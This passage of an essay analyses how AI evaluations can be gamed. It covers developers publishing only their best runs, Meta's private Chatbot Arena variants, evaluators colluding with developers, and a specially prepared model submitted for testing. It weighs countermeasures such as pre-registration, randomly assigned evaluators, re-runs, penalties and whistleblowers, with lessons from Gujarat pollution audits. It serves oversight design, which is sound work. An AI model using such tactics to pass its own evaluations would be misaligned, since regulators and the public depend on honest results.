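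The parties would gain less by repeating the same 1,000 requests, because only the model's random choices would vary. If the model always failed on the same requests, they would gain nothing. They would gain more by also varying the model, the system prompt or the grader between runs, since some combinations would score better for reasons other than luck.

A team may release results selectively without feeling that it is cheating. If it looks for technical faults only after a bad score, it will sometimes find a real one and discard the run. It will keep any good run with the same fault, because nobody checked that run.

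### The 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena

Developers have been able to do this on Chatbot Arena, where a model's score depends on users' votes and on the strength of its opponents. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, sampled comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and found 27 private variants that Meta was testing shortly before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that read images, and Google had ten on the main leaderboard. The developers did not have to publish the private variants' scores.

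Each score combines a model's skill with some luck in the votes. If β̂<sub>k</sub> is the estimated score of variant *k*, and the variants are equally good on average, then for two or more variants

E[ max( β̂<sub>1</sub>, …, β̂<sub>N</sub> ) ] > E[ β̂<sub>k</sub> ]

A developer that publishes only the best score will, on average, overstate its model's skill. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

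The site's operators, replying under the name Arena, objected that the gap between the two identical copies' scores is ordinary noise because their margins of error overlap. This is correct, but a developer exploits that noise when it publishes the best of several scores.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten variants. Arena replied that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Arena runs the site, and several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on it.

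Arena added that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that every developer could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It had stressed in an earlier reply that it publishes scores only for models that developers release. Willison objected that the earlier reply missed the main point, because a developer could still test dozens of variants and release whichever scored highest.

Arena's strongest defence is that people keep voting after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start fades. Under LMArena's September 2025 policy, a score based on pre-release votes is preliminary until enough new votes come in. Developers may still test several unreleased variants and withdraw them. Later data can't correct a sealed evaluation in the same way, because its enclave has shut down and the count of 12 is final.

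Trask and colleagues cite Meta's 27 private variants as a reason to improve AI evaluation, and write that Meta published the top scorer. Singh and colleagues did not have the variants' final scores, so they could show only that Meta had the opportunity to choose which one to publish. An enclave would not have removed that opportunity, because Meta could have run 27 sealed evaluations and signed only one.

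### Rivals with a common interest

Two organisations that distrust each other enough to need an enclave could still conspire to certify a misleading result. Each fears that the other will copy its secrets, but both can benefit from a good score.

The evaluator's signature is informative if the two parties have opposed interests in the score. A competing developer acting as the evaluator, for example, would gain from exposing a dangerous model. If it chose the questions and still signed a record of 12 unsafe replies, it probably looked for something worse and did not find it.

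But even competitors can want the same result. Two developers that test each other's models may both hope to convince a regulator that their industry needs no stricter rules. Each also knows that the other will soon be grading its model. Two states that have exceeded a treaty's limits might prefer reassuring the treaty body to exposing each other.

Scher and Thiergart present their survey as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance with a bilateral agreement. In that setting, each government wants to catch the other's violations. A third country that relies on their joint statement also has to consider whether the two have agreed to overlook something.

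Staff of Google, AVERI, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and MLCommons cooperated on the August 2026 trial and wrote its technical report together. Trask lists both Google and OpenMined as affiliations. Such cooperation is normal for a pilot and is not evidence of collusion. But everyone involved had a reason to want the method to succeed, so an outsider should not treat the evaluators as the developer's opponents.

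An outsider deciding how much to trust an evaluator's signature should therefore ask who chose the evaluator, who pays it, and what it would lose if the result proved false.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these incentives can matter. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), but the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

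Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test new rules. They took all 473 plants eligible for these audits in two industrial regions and randomly put about half under the new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
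- Staff of independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without announcing their visits.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in the air. When the engineers repeated the measurements, they found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the engineers found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

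The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so better auditors cannot explain the whole improvement. Plants under the new rules also polluted 28% less, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reports that in January 2015 the regulator introduced random assignment, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor the regulator can choose the assignments.

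An enclave would have prevented the Gujarat auditors from inventing a reading, because the chip signs only for software that ran, but they could still have measured at a convenient moment. Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run their cleaning equipment on those days. A developer that knows which model it will submit, and perhaps which questions to expect, has a similar advantage.

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other industries. They introduced the rules as a package, so they cannot tell how much each one contributed, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. They also observed only two years, and they suggest that the people who repeated the measurements might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

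The problem also occurs outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake.

### How possible collusion weakens a passing result

An outsider can calculate how much a passing result should change its mind. Suppose an honest test passes a safe model with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability *b*. The parties collude with probability *c*, and if they do, the model always passes. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a pass is for a safe model and for an unsafe one:

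LR = [ (1 − *c*)*a* + *c* ] / [ (1 − *c*)*b* + *c* ]

The outsider multiplies its earlier odds that the model is safe by this ratio. With *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.05, and with even odds at the start:

| Probability of collusion | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is safe after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 95% |
| 1% | 16.0 | 94% |
| 5% | 9.8 | 91% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 30% | 2.9 | 74% |

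The ratio can never exceed 1/*c*, where *c* is the probability of collusion, however good the test is. If *c* is 10%, a test that never passed an unsafe model by mistake would raise the ratio only from 6.6 to about 9.6. Halving *c* would raise it to 9.8 with the original test. Once the test is reasonably good, an outsider may gain more from an independent evaluator than from better questions.

The formula assumes that collusion is equally likely for safe and unsafe models. A developer with an unsafe model has more reason to collude, but this hardly changes the ratio. If developers colluded 10% of the time when their model was unsafe and never when it was safe, the ratio would still be about 6.6.

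A published failure divides the odds of safety by 19 whatever the value of *c*. Colluding parties in this analysis always report a pass, so a failure must come from an honest test. This would change if an evaluator and a competitor conspired to fail a model.

The same reasoning applies to selective release. If the parties run an honest test *N* times with fresh questions and publish a pass whenever they get one, an unsafe model passes with probability

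1 − (1 − *b*)<sup>N</sup>

With *b* = 0.05 and 20 runs, an unsafe model has a 64% chance of passing at least once. A safe model is almost certain to pass at least once, so the likelihood ratio falls from 19 to about 1.6, and the regulator learns little from the pass.

### Registering every run beforehand

If the parties published a signed plan before every run, outsiders in the example would see 20 plans and one result, and could count every missing result as a failure. Singh and colleagues want Chatbot Arena to follow a similar rule and permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. They also propose limiting private testing, for example to three variants per developer at a time.

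Registration does not reveal unregistered runs. The parties could rehearse on another machine until they found a favourable set of 1,000 requests, then register a run with that set. The evaluator can make such rehearsals less useful by committing to a large pool, say 50,000 requests, from which a public random number selects 1,000 after registration. The parties then could not choose a set because it had done well in rehearsal.

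Registration addresses only the choice among results. Even with a random draw, the pool might be easy, the developer might have seen it, or the weights might belong to a specially prepared model.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

An evaluator has less reason to write an easy test or share its questions if the developer cannot hire or fire the evaluator. A regulator could collect a fee from every developer, pay evaluators from a common fund and assign them at random, as in Gujarat. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, argues for funding audits independently of the audited organisations.

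Random assignment works best with many evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 42 auditing firms in its first year and 34 in its second, but few organisations can test a leading AI model. If there are only three, a developer can stay on good terms with all of them. The developer can also offer the assigned evaluator other work or later hire its staff, so the rules would have to cover those arrangements too.

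Even with the common fund, evaluators share the whole industry's interest in demand for the systems they test, and they might worry that a damaging result would reduce it. The developer could also still submit a special model without the evaluator's cooperation.

### A third signature

The parties could add a signatory that would benefit from finding a fault, such as a competing developer, a consumer organisation or an institute from a rival state. If this signatory reads the test suite before the run, it can object to easy questions. It could also write half of the questions and send them directly to the enclave, so the other two parties never see them.

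The enclave would then report a separate count for each half. Suppose the model gave 3 unsafe replies to the evaluator's 500 requests and 20 to the third party's 500. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. The third party might have written harder requests, but the regulator would know to compare the two halves and ask whether the developer had seen the evaluator's.

A signatory with opposed interests may also refuse to sign a fair result, so the parties should let it publish objections instead of giving it a veto. If it reads the evaluator's questions, it could leak them too. It might also come to share the other parties' interest, as two rival developers can when they both face new regulation.

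### A right to demand a re-run

A regulator that can order another run, with questions from an evaluator it chooses, can replace a lucky result with a fresh one. In the example, the new run would produce about 20 unsafe replies on average, however many runs the parties had discarded. If it produced exactly 20, the interval would be 1.3% to 3.1%.

One re-run of this size would rarely prove that the parties had cheated. It would take at least 24 unsafe replies to show that the rate had changed, and a model with a true rate of 2.0% would give that many only about 21% of the time. The regulator should therefore use the new result to correct its estimate, and look for other evidence before it accuses anyone.

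New questions also counter an easy suite and shared questions, as long as the parties don't see the new ones beforehand. The regulator doesn't need to repeat every evaluation. In Gujarat, engineers checked only a fifth of the readings, but auditors couldn't predict which ones.

If the developer had prepared a special model for the evaluation, rerunning the evaluation on the same weights would reproduce the misleading result. The regulator would have to compare those weights with the model used in the public service. It also has to prevent the new evaluator from colluding with the developer.

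### Penalties and whistleblowers

A penalty discourages collusion only if the parties think somebody might discover it. If a party would gain *G*, outsiders would discover the deception with probability *q*, and the penalty would be *F*, collusion loses money on average when

*qF* > *G*

With a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain to deter cheating. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor that filed false reports, but hardly anyone checked the reports.

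The plants also responded to likely penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. When the audits became more accurate, only the most polluting plants reduced their emissions. Similarly, AI developers probably won't change much if a regulator receives honest evaluations but never acts on bad results.

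The regulator can make penalties easier to apply by requiring both parties to sign a statement that the record lists every run of the suite on those weights and that nobody showed the developer the questions. A party that hid 19 runs would then have signed a false statement, and could not claim that nobody had asked about other runs.

Employees can expose all of these deceptions, including the special model, if the law protects them from retaliation. Auditors can also look for evidence inside the company. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes a proposal with four levels of audit. A second-level audit would take months, include staff interviews and reveal cherry-picked results. The fourth level is meant to detect deliberate deception and would require years of full access to internal information.

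These methods work only if someone knows about the deception and is willing to report it. Many people might know about 20 secret runs, but one employee could leak a test suite without telling anyone, and a small team could prepare a special model. The regulator can encourage reporting with rewards and a confidential channel, but silence is only weak evidence that the parties were honest.
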